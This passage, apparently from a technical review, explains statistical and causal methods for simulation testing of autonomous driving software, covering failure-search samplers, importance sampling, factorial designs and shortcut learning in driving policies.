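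VerifAI also offers **simulated annealing**, which makes small changes to the current scenario and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The 2019 paper lists it as passive, but the current documentation lists it as active. The documentation seems right, since which changes are accepted depends on the scores.

Constraints complicate any active search, because Scenic rejects scenes that violate them, and a rejected scene never gets a score. By default, the sampler receives a special value marking the rejection. The tester can substitute a number, but a low one would steer the search toward scenes that can't be run.

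### Balancing new regions against known failures

The **bandit sampler** addresses the cross-entropy sampler's habit of returning to the same weakness. Its name comes from the problem of choosing among slot machines whose payouts are unknown. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, treat each bucket as a machine and a failure as a payout. For each parameter, the sampler chooses the bucket with the highest value of

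*Q* = *m* + √(2 × ln(*t*) / *T*),

where *m* is the share of runs in that bucket that failed, *T* is the number of runs in the bucket and *t* is the number of runs in total. After 100 runs, a bucket with 30 failures in 60 runs has a *Q* of 0.5 + 0.39 = 0.89. A bucket with no failures in five runs has a *Q* of 0 + 1.36, so the sampler tries that one next. Like the cross-entropy sampler, it keeps separate counts for each parameter, so it has the same trouble with combinations.

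Viswanadha and colleagues compared the samplers on seven CARLA scenarios, with 30 minutes of computing for each. The bandit sampler found more failures than Halton sampling. It found slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but a more varied set. Running five simulators in parallel multiplied the number of runs by 2.7 to 5.0, a more dependable gain than any change of sampler. A run counted as a failure if the cars' centres came within five metres of each other. Two cars side by side in neighbouring 3.5-metre lanes would be closer than that, so some of the failures may have been harmless.

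The team also used the bandit sampler for several requirements at once. The Ego approached a junction with five other vehicles and had to keep its distance from each. When the tester ranked the five requirements, the search broke four of them using one simulator and all five using parallel simulators. Without a ranking, it broke three with one simulator and four with parallel simulators. The cross-entropy sampler found no failures when only a run that broke all five requirements counted as one, as one would expect if runs that broke three or four gave it no guidance.

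More recent tools combine such searches with better infrastructure. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) connects 12 driving systems and five published test methods to CARLA. It uses evolutionary search, which alters a group of scenarios, runs them and keeps the most promising for further changes. In one failure it found, a driving system built on a vision-language model stood still for a long time because it misidentified a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. Drivora's scenario format is called OpenScenario but isn't the ASAM standard. *SimFusion* (2026) saves time by combining a faster, less detailed simulator with a detailed one, which cut the number of detailed runs by up to 31.4% on average.

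### A right turn in CARLA

Fremont and colleagues give the clearest published example of Scenic and VerifAI working together. They tested a simple driving agent that comes with CARLA and has a planner and a controller but no perception. In their scenario, the Ego approaches a junction to turn right, and its traffic light changes to green. A crossing car runs a red light, so the Ego has to decide whether to yield or go.

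The Scenic program varied three conditions:

- The light changed when the distance between the two cars fell to a value between 10 and 30 metres.
- The crossing car drove at 5 to 12 m/s.
- The test took place at a random four-way junction on the map.

The 2020 preprint gives the range for the light as 10 to 20 metres but places most of the failures between 15 and 25 metres, which would be impossible with that range. The journal version corrects the range to 10 to 30 metres.

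VerifAI ran 2,000 simulations on each of two CARLA maps, with the requirement that the cars stay more than five metres apart. About 21% of the runs on Town05 and 17% on Town03 violated this requirement. With that many random runs, each figure has a 95% margin of error of less than two percentage points, so the difference between the maps is probably real. On both maps, the distance at which the traffic light changed affected the results most.

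The agent failed much more often at some junctions than at others, and most often where the roads had four lanes and the turning radius was about 6.5 metres. When the team tested it again at such junctions, the two cars often merged into the same lane at the same time. This situation arose from the shape of the road without anyone programming it, and a tester who used only one junction would have missed it.

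The program drew distances and speeds uniformly, so these percentages are a poor estimate of how often the agent would fail at right turns in traffic, where few crossing cars run a red light.

### Looking for the most likely failure

A search can also produce failures that are too unlikely to be worth fixing. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. At every time step, it varies disturbances such as errors in the measured position of another car. It uses reinforcement learning to find the sequence of disturbances *x* with the highest probability *p*(*x*) among those that end in a failure.

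Suppose the errors in ten successive readings are independent and normally distributed. One sequence has a single error of four standard deviations and nine readings with no error. Another has ten errors of one standard deviation each. The second sequence is about 20 times as likely, because the probability density falls as the sum of the squared errors rises, and that sum is 16 for the first sequence and 10 for the second. If both sequences cause a crash, the second deserves attention first.

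In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried this on a commercial driving system for lorries. They also trained a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use, to produce a varied set of failures. Both methods found simulated collisions in merges and cut-ins where ordinary random simulation found none. This is stronger evidence for such methods than most earlier work, which used simple academic driving software. But the most likely failure can be very unlikely, and its probability is not the total probability of all failures.

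### Why a search cannot supply a failure rate

An active sampler chooses scenarios similar to those in which the software has already failed. The share of failures in its results therefore rises as the search improves, even though the software stays the same. In the aircraft study, the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres made up 20% of the original distribution and 95% of the final one.

The percentage is also useless for comparing two versions of the software. Suppose the old version crashes at every gap below 15 metres and the new one only at gaps below 12 metres. A good search soon concentrates on the failing gaps of either version, so 80% of the tests might end in a crash for both. The percentage could even be higher for the new version if the search happened to find the dangerous gaps sooner.

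*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) also distinguishes between discovering failures and estimating the overall failure rate. Its method searches for varied failures, balancing unexplored regions against regions already known to be dangerous, and does not try to estimate the rate.

### Correcting the rate with importance sampling

Importance sampling reweights the results of deliberately difficult tests to estimate the natural failure rate. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability of scenario *x* in natural traffic and *q*(*x*) for its probability in the tests. Each run gets the weight

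*w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

and the estimated natural failure rate after *n* runs is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *w*(*x*) over all the runs that failed.

A case that comes up 50 times too often in the tests thus counts for one fiftieth of a failure. In the following illustration, close cut-ins are 1% of natural cut-ins but half of 1,000 tests:

| | Close cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of natural cut-ins | 1% | 99% |
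| Share of tests | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each run | 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98 |
| Failures | 20 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Contribution to the natural rate | 20 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.04% | 0% |

The raw share of failures is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, but the estimated natural rate is 0.04%, or one failure in 2,500 cut-ins. Sampling 1,000 cut-ins at their natural frequencies would have produced only about ten close ones, and there would have been a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

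The calculation assumes that the tests within each group follow the natural distribution. If the tester spread the close gaps evenly between 5 and 15 metres while real drivers mostly leave 12 to 15, each gap needs its own weight. The natural share of close cut-ins also has to be right. If it is really 2%, the estimate doubles.

The estimate is also sensitive to the column with no failures. A single failure among the other cut-ins would have added 1.98 / 1,000, or about 0.2 percentage points, and raised the estimate sixfold. With no failures in 500 tests, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. So 0.04% is the best estimate from these data, but they don't rule out a rate more than ten times as high. To show that ordinary cut-ins contribute no more than 0.04%, the tester would need about 7,400 of them without a failure. Concentrating on the hard cases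 therefore works well only if the tester has good reason to believe that failures are rare in the easy ones.

The problem gets worse if the tests include almost no easy cases. With 999 close cut-ins and one ordinary one, the ordinary run has a weight of 990. If it passes, it adds nothing to the estimated failure rate, but if it fails, the estimate jumps to 99% or more. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same danger in estimating rare failures of language models. When the test distribution misses part of the region where failures occur, the weights can become so large that the estimate is unreliable.

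One safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the tests from natural traffic. If that share is 10%, *q*(*x*) is never less than a tenth of *p*(*x*), so no weight can exceed 10. With few simulations, it can still be hard to put a confidence level on an estimate that is right on average. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes this point and derives bounds for limited numbers of runs.

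Weighting the results of an active search generally can't produce a valid estimate of how often failures occur. The bandit sampler always picks the highest-scoring bucket, except in a tie, so at any moment most of the other buckets have zero probability of being sampled, and no weight can correct for cases that had no chance of being tested. It is cleaner to search first, use the findings to design a fixed test distribution that includes some natural traffic, and then draw new runs from that distribution.

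### What a test with no failures shows

If none of *n* random runs fails, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 / *n* at 95% confidence. The mileage argument uses the same calculation, with miles in place of simulated runs. After 3,000 random cut-ins without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate below about 0.1% at that confidence level.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and drawn from the distribution that the claim is about. If gaps are sampled uniformly, the bound applies to uniformly distributed gaps. The tester also has to count every run and keep the software unchanged. If the tester fixes a fault after run 2,000 and stops at run 3,000, the new version has only 1,000 runs and a bound of 0.3%.

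An active search that finds no failures doesn't provide such a bound, because its runs depend on one another. Halton runs aren't random either, but Viswanadha and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for them as an approximation. They didn't calculate intervals for the active samplers.

Even a valid bound on the failure rate may be too weak to be useful. Suppose a car meets one cut-in every 100 kilometres. An upper bound of 0.1% per cut-in would still allow a failure every 100,000 kilometres, which a busy taxi covers in about a year.

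Plain random sampling is impractical for estimating very low failure rates. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example from structural engineering with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. For most sample sizes tried, the majority of estimates were exactly zero. All 30 repetitions contained at least one failure only when the sample size reached 256,000 per repetition, and even then they averaged fewer than four failures each.

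Subset simulation estimates such small probabilities in stages. For the cut-in, the tester might first estimate how often the gap falls below ten metres, then how often runs that do so also fall below five, then two, then zero. If each step has a probability of 10%, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. With 500 runs at each stage, this takes 2,000 runs. Plain sampling would produce an average of 0.2 collisions in that many runs. To reach each new stage, the program slightly alters the most dangerous scenarios so far, in a way that preserves their natural relative frequencies.

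The method needs a score that falls gradually before a failure. A sudden fault, such as a camera losing sight of a car, may occur without any earlier change in the measured distance. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods in industry, said they already used similar techniques and that the main limitation was the large number of parameters.

### Accelerated testing in continuous traffic

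In the cut-in examples, the tester chooses a few numbers before each run. Real traffic is a long series of decisions by many drivers, nearly all of them uneventful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to this kind of traffic. Other cars mostly drove according to probabilities learned from real traffic. At dangerous moments, a neural network made one of them more likely to make a hostile maneuver, such as cutting in. The team trained this network only on safety-critical moments, because it could learn almost nothing from the rest.

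The weight of a drive is the product of the weights at all the moments where the program changed the probabilities. Suppose a driver would naturally cut in at a given moment with a probability of 0.1%, and the program raises this to 20%. A crash after that cut-in gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005, so 200 such crashes count as one.

The program must intervene rarely to keep the weights from becoming too large. With the same numbers, if it raised the probability of a cut-in to 20% at each of 100 successive moments, a drive with no cut-in would have a natural probability of about 90% but would occur in only one in five billion tests. Its weight would be over four billion, so a crash in such a drive would outweigh all other results in the estimate.

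Feng and colleagues reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in natural traffic. This speed-up applies to estimating crash rates in the modelled traffic. They also tried the method with the driving software Autoware on test tracks, where a real car reacted to simulated vehicles. In *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) notes that the work dealt mainly with moving objects and road layout but could be extended to weather.

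Two successors, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), make the idea part of a broader safety assessment. Their program changes the behaviour of one nearby vehicle and leaves the others driving naturally. It draws that vehicle's manoeuvres from a weighted average of the natural distribution and one that favours dangerous ones.

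The program judges which manoeuvres are dangerous using a surrogate model, a simplified stand-in for the tested car, which can be wrong. If the surrogate handles cut-ins from the left easily, the program might rate them as harmless even though the real software fails at them. The test still includes such cut-ins through the natural part of the mixture, but they may be so rare there that the estimate takes a long time to settle.

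Both papers describe the resulting crash rate as unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions. The average matches the crash rate in the traffic model, which the 2025 paper checked against real crash rates and crash types. If the model gives almost no probability to a driver cutting in and then braking hard, a crash after that manoeuvre gets a weight close to zero, even if such drivers are common where the car will be used.

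## Finding which feature the agent responds to

A search for failures produces a list of runs that went wrong. Each run has dozens of features, such as speeds, colours, weather and road shape, and the list doesn't show which of them mattered. To find out, the tester can rewrite one failure as a scenario program, keep most of its features fixed and vary the rest.

### One car, three boxes

Fremont and colleagues studied SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in an image. They used Scenic to arrange the cars and the video game Grand Theft Auto V to render the images. The team trained the network on 4,000 images with one to four cars each, then tested it under three sets of conditions. They measured precision, the share of boxes that correctly mark a car, and recall, the share of cars that get a correct box.

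| Test images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Good conditions (noon, sunny) | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Bad conditions (midnight, rain) | 72.8% | 92.8% |

On rainy nights the network still found most of the cars, but more of its bounding boxes were wrong. Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training images included too few rainy nights. The test can't show whether darkness or rain caused the extra errors, because the good and bad conditions differ in both. Two more sets of images, for clear nights and rainy days, would have separated the two effects.

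The team then picked a single image that the network had misread. It showed one car from behind, at a slight angle, and the network drew three boxes, for a precision of 33.3%. They wrote nine variants of the scene, each letting some features vary and keeping the others fixed, and generated 150 images from each variant. If precision rises sharply when a feature is free to vary, its original value probably contributed to the error.

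| Features free to vary | Precision |
|---|---|
| Car model and colour | 80.3% |
| Background | 50.5% |
| Position and angle, by small amounts | 62.8% |
| Position, staying close to the camera | 53.1% |
| Position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9% |
| Position and angle | 67.5% |
| Background, car model and colour | 61.3% |
| Position, staying close, with the same apparent angle | 52.4% |
| Position, staying close, and car model | 58.6% |

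Fremont and colleagues concluded that the car's model, its closeness to the camera and the viewing angle all contributed, and that the background mattered least. They also found that the car's model made little difference at close range.

Each variant produced roughly 190 to 300 boxes, so a difference of less than about eight points between two variants could be due to chance. Freeing the model and colour along with the background raised precision by 10.8 points, clearly above that limit. No variant freed the colour alone, so colour may have contributed to this gain too. The evidence for angle and closeness is weaker, because the difference for angle (58.9% against 67.5%) is near the limit and the difference for closeness (52.4% against 58.9%) is below it.

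All nine variants also scored better than the original image, but this means little. The team had chosen that image because the network failed on it, and almost any change to an unusually bad case will improve the score, so the variants are best compared with one another.

Such a comparison casts some doubt on the conclusion about the background. When the car's model and colour varied, precision was 80.3% with the original background and 61.3% with others. The original background apparently made most cars easier to detect, though it hadn't helped with the misread one. Its effect seems to depend on the car in front of it, which statisticians call an interaction.

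A better test of a suspected cause is to act on it. Fremont and colleagues replaced 400 of the training images, or 10%, retrained the network and tested it on 400 generic images:

| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the misread image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

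With the close-up images, the share of wrong boxes fell from 17.1% to 12.6%, but recall also fell by about one percentage point. The copies, a form of ordinary image augmentation, made the network worse, presumably because it adapted too closely to a single picture. The shallow-angle images may have helped less for a similar reason.

The gain is evidence that closeness is a cause but doesn't prove it, since training on hard examples can help for other reasons. In a separate experiment, the team replaced 5% of an existing training set with images of partly hidden cars. Over eight training runs, average precision on such cars rose from 62.8% to 68.9%, and performance on the original kind of image did not fall.

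### What changing one feature at a time misses

Suppose the other car has cut in and is now directly ahead of the Ego. It slows down, so the gap closes and its brake lights come on. The Ego brakes, and the tester wants to know whether it responds to the gap or to the lights. A factorial design answers this by testing every combination of the two. The table shows how often the Ego brakes (all the numbers are illustrations):

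| | Brake lights on | Brake lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Gap closing | 98% | 40% |
| Gap not closing | 55% | 2% |

The main effect of a factor is the change it makes, averaged over the levels of the other factor:

gap: ((98 − 55) + (40 − 2)) / 2 = 40.5 points

lights: ((98 − 40) + (55 − 2)) / 2 = 55.5 points.

The Ego responds to both the gap and the lights, but more to the lights. Changing the gap makes a difference of 43 points when the lights are on and 38 when they are off, so the two features interact little.

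The table is still needed alongside the main effects. The 40% braking rate is the most dangerous result, because the Ego fails to brake in six out of ten runs in which it is closing on a car without brake lights. The 55% rate is a smaller problem, and some of that braking may be sensible caution.

A tester who changes one feature at a time would start with both present, then switch off the lights, then turn them back on and stop the gap from closing. That covers three of the four cells. The tester would find effects of 58 points for the lights and 43 for the gap, which is about right for this Ego.

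Removing one feature at a time would give a badly wrong result for an Ego that brakes 98% of the time when it detects a closing gap, brake lights or both, and 2% of the time otherwise. When both are present, removing either one leaves the braking rate at 98%, because the other still triggers braking. The tester would conclude that neither feature matters, although nearly all the braking depends on them. The full design also tests the scenario with neither feature, where the rate falls to 2%, and gives each feature a main effect of 48 percentage points.

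The single-flip criterion in *STADA* doesn't measure such effects, only whether each single change occurred.

A full factorial design needs many runs. Six features with two levels each make 64 combinations, and every one needs repeated runs. Testers can run a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations instead, but then they can't separate some effects. For example, in the four-run covering array for rain, night and a lorry cutting in, the lorry cuts in only when it is either raining or dark but not both. An apparent effect of the lorry could therefore be an interaction between rain and darkness. A reasonable plan is to screen many features with a fraction, then test every combination of the two or three that seem to matter.

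### Why ordinary traffic cannot separate the two

In ordinary traffic, a car that slows down ahead of the Ego nearly always shows its brake lights, so the two occur together, as the cut-in and the indicator did in the earlier example. The recordings therefore fill only two cells of the table, those with 98% and 2%. These differ by 96 points, the sum of the two main effects (40.5 and 55.5). More recordings of this kind would make the estimate of that sum more precise but wouldn't show how much each feature contributes to it.

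The two main effects differ by 55.5 − 40.5 = 15 points. This always equals the difference between the two mixed cells, here 55% and 40%. Ordinary traffic provides almost no data for those two cells.

Exceptions include cars with failed bulbs and drivers who rest a foot on the brake pedal. But if only ten of 1,000 slowing cars have no working lights, a 40% rate measured on those ten has a margin of error of about 30 points. The ten cars may also be older or dirtier than the rest, which could explain the result instead.

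In simulation, the tester can run the same number of tests in all four cells. But even with 100 runs in each, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the result barely shows that the lights matter more. The tester should also check the accepted scenes, because constraints can make features coincide again, as the two-second rule did with speed and gap.

### Matched pairs with the same seed

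Much of the variation between runs comes from conditions other than the feature under test, such as the gap and the weather. Matched pairs remove most of this variation. The tester runs a scenario with the brake lights on, then runs it again with the lights off and the same random seed, which keeps the speeds, gap and weather the same. The tester then subtracts one result from the other.

The gain depends on how closely the two results follow each other from seed to seed. If *A* is the result with the lights on and *B* the result with them off, then

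Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 × Cov(*A*, *B*).

Suppose the smallest distance between the cars has a standard deviation of 3 metres in both conditions. With separate seeds, the covariance is zero, so the variance of the difference between conditions is 9 + 9 = 18. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.8, the variance is 18 − 2 × 0.8 × 9 = 3.6, so 20 matched pairs are as informative as 100 unmatched ones. Pairing reduces the variance only if the correlation is positive. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) derives the same condition for economic simulations with learning agents.

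In Scenic, the tester can keep the same `--seed` and set the feature with `--param`, so that changing the feature doesn't affect the other random draws.

A shared seed still doesn't guarantee two identical starts. In *BranchDrive*, Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon (2026) brought a simulated car in CARLA to the same decision point 13 times to test an expert driver's choice and 12 alternatives, such as braking or steering left. They replayed the route from the beginning each time with the same map, scenario and seed, but they explicitly don't assume that the simulator's hidden state was identical.

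They compared speeds, positions and controls before the decision point, and trained classifiers to guess from this history which manoeuvre would follow. A correct guess would have meant that the runs already differed. Of 24,116 attempted runs, 7,878 passed all their checks, including those for missing data. Someone testing the brake lights can similarly compare each pair of runs up to the moment the lights come on.

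It also helps to run some pairs in which nothing changes. If the Ego's braking differs in 10% of these, a difference in 12% of the pairs where the lights change is poor evidence that the lights matter.

The tester should let the two runs diverge once the feature has changed. An Ego that brakes for the lights falls back, and the gap may never become dangerous. The final outcome thus includes everything that followed from the first reaction. The tester should record both the first reaction and the final outcome, because a feature can strongly affect early braking without changing the number of crashes.

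### How imitation teaches the wrong cue

Many driving systems learn by imitation, from recordings of what an expert driver saw and did. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes why this easily goes wrong. In its example, one network learns from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard hidden. The first network can match the recordings very well by braking when the light is on, but it drives badly on the road because the light only comes on after the car has started to brake. The second network drives better, even though it has less information.

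de Haan and colleagues reproduced this in simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the network's input. In the game Pong, the network with the extra information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't seen, but scored worse when it played. They also cite a driving study in which a network that received the car's recent path had 6.5 collisions on average, against 3.4 for one that didn't. A good score on recorded driving therefore doesn't rule out a bad cue.

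The remedy was to train one network that could work with any subset of the input features, then find the right subset by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the network drive. The logic is the same as in the factorial test. Setting the dashboard light by hand doesn't change the expert's braking, so the light isn't a cause of it. Doing the same to the trained network shows whether the network uses the light, which a tester usually also wants to know.

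*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) covers the common case where the misleading feature is the driver's own previous action. Because people mostly keep doing what they did a moment ago, a network can do well in training by repeating that action.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found a similar fault, which they call the inertia problem, in a network driving in CARLA. In the training data, a car that is stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stays still in the next moment. The network learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it sometimes stopped and never set off again. These failures became more common as the team added training data, because the extra data contained the same correlation.

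The team reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, the success rate rose from 66% to 90%. In dense traffic it rose only from 13% to 24%, and some cars still failed to restart.

Codevilla and colleagues also noticed that their network reacted better to common car models and colours than to rare ones. Two networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds failed in different ways. One had more collisions, while the other stopped too often and ran out of time. A shortcut found in one network may therefore be absent from another that differs only in its seed.

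### Removing one feature from a familiar scene

More recent studies look for shortcuts by editing scenes that the driving system normally handles well. For *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that receives a list of objects instead of camera images, which made it easy to move or delete an object and see how the planned path changed.

One research team's planner had learned to drive around construction sites in CARLA. When the team deleted the traffic cones but left the large warning sign blocking the lane, the planner planned to drive straight on. When they moved the whole site to the opposite lane, it swerved anyway. It seems to have learned a fixed reaction to cones, regardless of whether anything was in the way.

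Another test varied the car's heading. The expert driver in the training data passed an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was free, so a turned car was a reliable sign that the road was clear. The team manually rotated the car while traffic was approaching. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to that of normal driving.

Another test used a cut-in, in which a parked car pulls out in front of the Ego. The planner slowed down correctly until the distance fell below 6 metres, then planned to drive on at 36 km/h. CARLA times the parked car's start according to the Ego's speed. The planner had learned to recognise the scene and braked too early, which delayed the other car and led to distances that never occurred in training. A test at the usual distances would have missed this failure.

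The planner doesn't receive the car's speed as an input, because in early trials it did more harm, through causal confusion, than good. Leaving speed out is one way to avoid the inertia problem, but then the planner can't detect whether the car has already stopped.

These edits changed the input at one moment, and the team read the plan without letting the car continue. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) followed up with complete drives in *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other a deliberate change to it. They tested seven learned driving systems, with three seeds each.

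On average, the success rate was 22.8% lower on the changed routes. The success rate of a rule-based driver with access to the exact positions of all objects dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%, which shows that nearly all the changed routes were still passable. Without this control, harder routes could have explained the lower success rate.

The construction sites produced some of the largest drops. The score in the table combines CARLA's driving score with the success rate and runs from 0 to 100.

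| Change to the construction site | Driving system | Familiar | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones removed, warning sign left | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Warning sign removed | SimLingo | 76 | 56 |

The first row confirms the earlier finding about cones in complete drives. PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of the objects, so a perception error can't be the cause. The reverse test gave a matching result. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre when the construction site was in the next lane and blocked nothing. The two tests resemble the mixed cells of the factorial table, since one has the obstacle but no cones and the other has cones but no obstacle in the lane.

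The second row is harder to interpret. TransFuser++ uses a laser scanner as well as a camera, and Gerstenecker and colleagues think it had learned the sign's shape in the laser data, because the performance of the camera-only SimLingo dropped much less. But the two systems differ in many other ways. A more direct test would be to remove the sign from the camera image alone, then from the laser data alone, then from both.

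In another pair, a vehicle takes the Ego's right of way at a junction. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 had noticeably more collisions when it was an ordinary car than when it was an emergency vehicle, although the danger came from the vehicle's movement in both cases. Both agents seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take the Ego's right of way.

The cause of a lower score isn't always the obvious one. With snow and stickers on the stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line, which CARLA penalises.

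Some of the changes in Fail2Drive also require new behaviour. If lorries block the whole road, the Ego has to stop and wait instead of driving around them, so a failure could come from a missing skill or from a misleading cue. The 100 pairs of routes are spread over 17 types of scenario, so the results for a single change rest on only about six pairs.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, removed a pedestrian from photographs of 246 real street scenes and compared the paths that six driving systems planned with and without the pedestrian. They tested each scene at several speeds. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's position. The pedestrian's presence shifted the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9%).

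Editing an image can itself disturb a network, so the team also pasted patches of artificial background onto empty road. The patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. For a second comparison, the team darkened the images to look like night, which on average moved every system's path more than removing the pedestrian did.

The 1.9% figure is evidence that the pedestrian had little influence on the plan at that moment. It doesn't mean that these systems would hit the other 98% of pedestrians. The plans covered 2.5 seconds and the cars never drove them, so the test didn't count braking that would have come a moment later.

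### Responses that fit more than one explanation

Controlled tests show which features affect the driving, but only within the range tested. If the cut-in tests ran at 36 to 72 km/h, the 55.5 points for the brake lights apply to those speeds, and the lights might matter much less at 110 km/h.

A feature's name also rarely describes everything the feature changes. Switching on the brake lights adds two bright red patches to the image. The Ego may be responding to red patches of any kind, in which case a red bag on the back seat would have a similar effect. The tester can check this by adding the bag, but must first think of the possibility.

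Inferring what an agent's behaviour is directed at is harder still. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may have learned to find the cup, or to find the bowl and reach beside it, and it succeeds either way. Moving the bowl would distinguish the two, because the robot would reach for the cup in the first case and beside the bowl's new position in the second.

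In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a driving system's camera input with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same places. The system could no longer detect any traffic, yet it scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a popular benchmark with four-second plans, compared with 93.7 for the version with cameras. In complete CARLA drives, the score fell much further, from 61.0 to 34.7.

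Even so, the system without cameras passed all five routes in which a car merges onto the motorway ahead of it. It had learned to slow down before the merge every time. A tester would see the Ego slow down and the other car join safely, just as with a system that had detected the car. Removing the other car would reveal the difference, because a system that drives from memory would still slow down.

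That works because the two explanations imply different behaviour on an empty road. Some explanations differ only in situations that are difficult or impossible to stage. Suppose a driving agent was trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for every collision the simulator recorded. It may have learned to avoid collisions or to avoid recorded collisions. As long as the simulator records every crash, both goals lead to the same braking in every cell of every factorial design. Adding cells helps only if one of them contains a crash that the simulator fails to record.

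Learning from human judgments has the same difficulty. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments in which robots inferred a goal from people's choices between pairs of movements. The inferred goal could still rest on the wrong features after many comparisons.

The tester can rule out any goal that would have made the agent respond differently. Several goals will usually remain. To choose between two of them, the tester has to find a situation in which they would lead to different actions.

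## Checking whether simulated results hold on real roads

A factorial test in CARLA can show that the Ego brakes for brake lights. But the driving software received only CARLA's rendering of those lights, so it might respond differently to a real car. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this difference can mislead a tester. A false alarm is a failure that occurs in simulation but not in reality, and engineers waste time on it. False confidence arises when driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, so real failures never appear in the tests. False confidence is more dangerous because hardly anyone investigates a test that passed.

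### Where simulation and reality differ

Rendering matters most for software that relies on cameras. *REAP* (2026), a paper on automated parking, attributes a noticeable visual difference between CARLA's images and real ones to CARLA's hand-built 3D models, and rebuilds real scenes instead. If CARLA draws brake lights brighter than real ones, they could have a large effect on the software in simulation and a small one on the road.

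Sensor models cause similar problems. A simulated laser scanner may return fewer points than a real one, and a simulated camera may have no dirt on its lens.

Errors in the simulated physics can change a test result even if the driving software perceives everything correctly. In the cut-in at 100 km/h, the careful human driver from UN Regulation 157 needs a gap of 12.1 metres to avoid a crash, assuming dry-road braking of about 7.6 m/s². If a wet road allows only 4 m/s² (an illustrative figure), the same driver needs 13.9 metres. At a gap of 13 metres, a simulator that draws rain but keeps dry-road grip would therefore show the driver avoiding a crash that would happen on the real road.

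Simulated people can also give way too readily, which hides aggressive driving by the Ego. Learned traffic models have a further problem in tests because they control only some of the road users, while the Ego follows its own software. *Beyond Simulation* (2025) tries to reduce this problem with extra training.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and real roads. In about three quarters, researchers tried to reduce these differences, but only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as the quality of the sensor data and the safety of the resulting drive. More realistic images don't in themselves show that a test would have the same result on the road.

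### Repeating simulated cases on a test track

The most direct check is to repeat the simulated cases with a real car. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software. They installed it in a Lincoln saloon with a laser scanner and cameras and ran the car at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. For the simulations, they rebuilt part of the site in the LGSVL simulator from laser scans and photographs.

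In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. A Scenic program varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long they hesitated (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 metres apart. VerifAI ran 1,294 cases, and about 2% violated this requirement.

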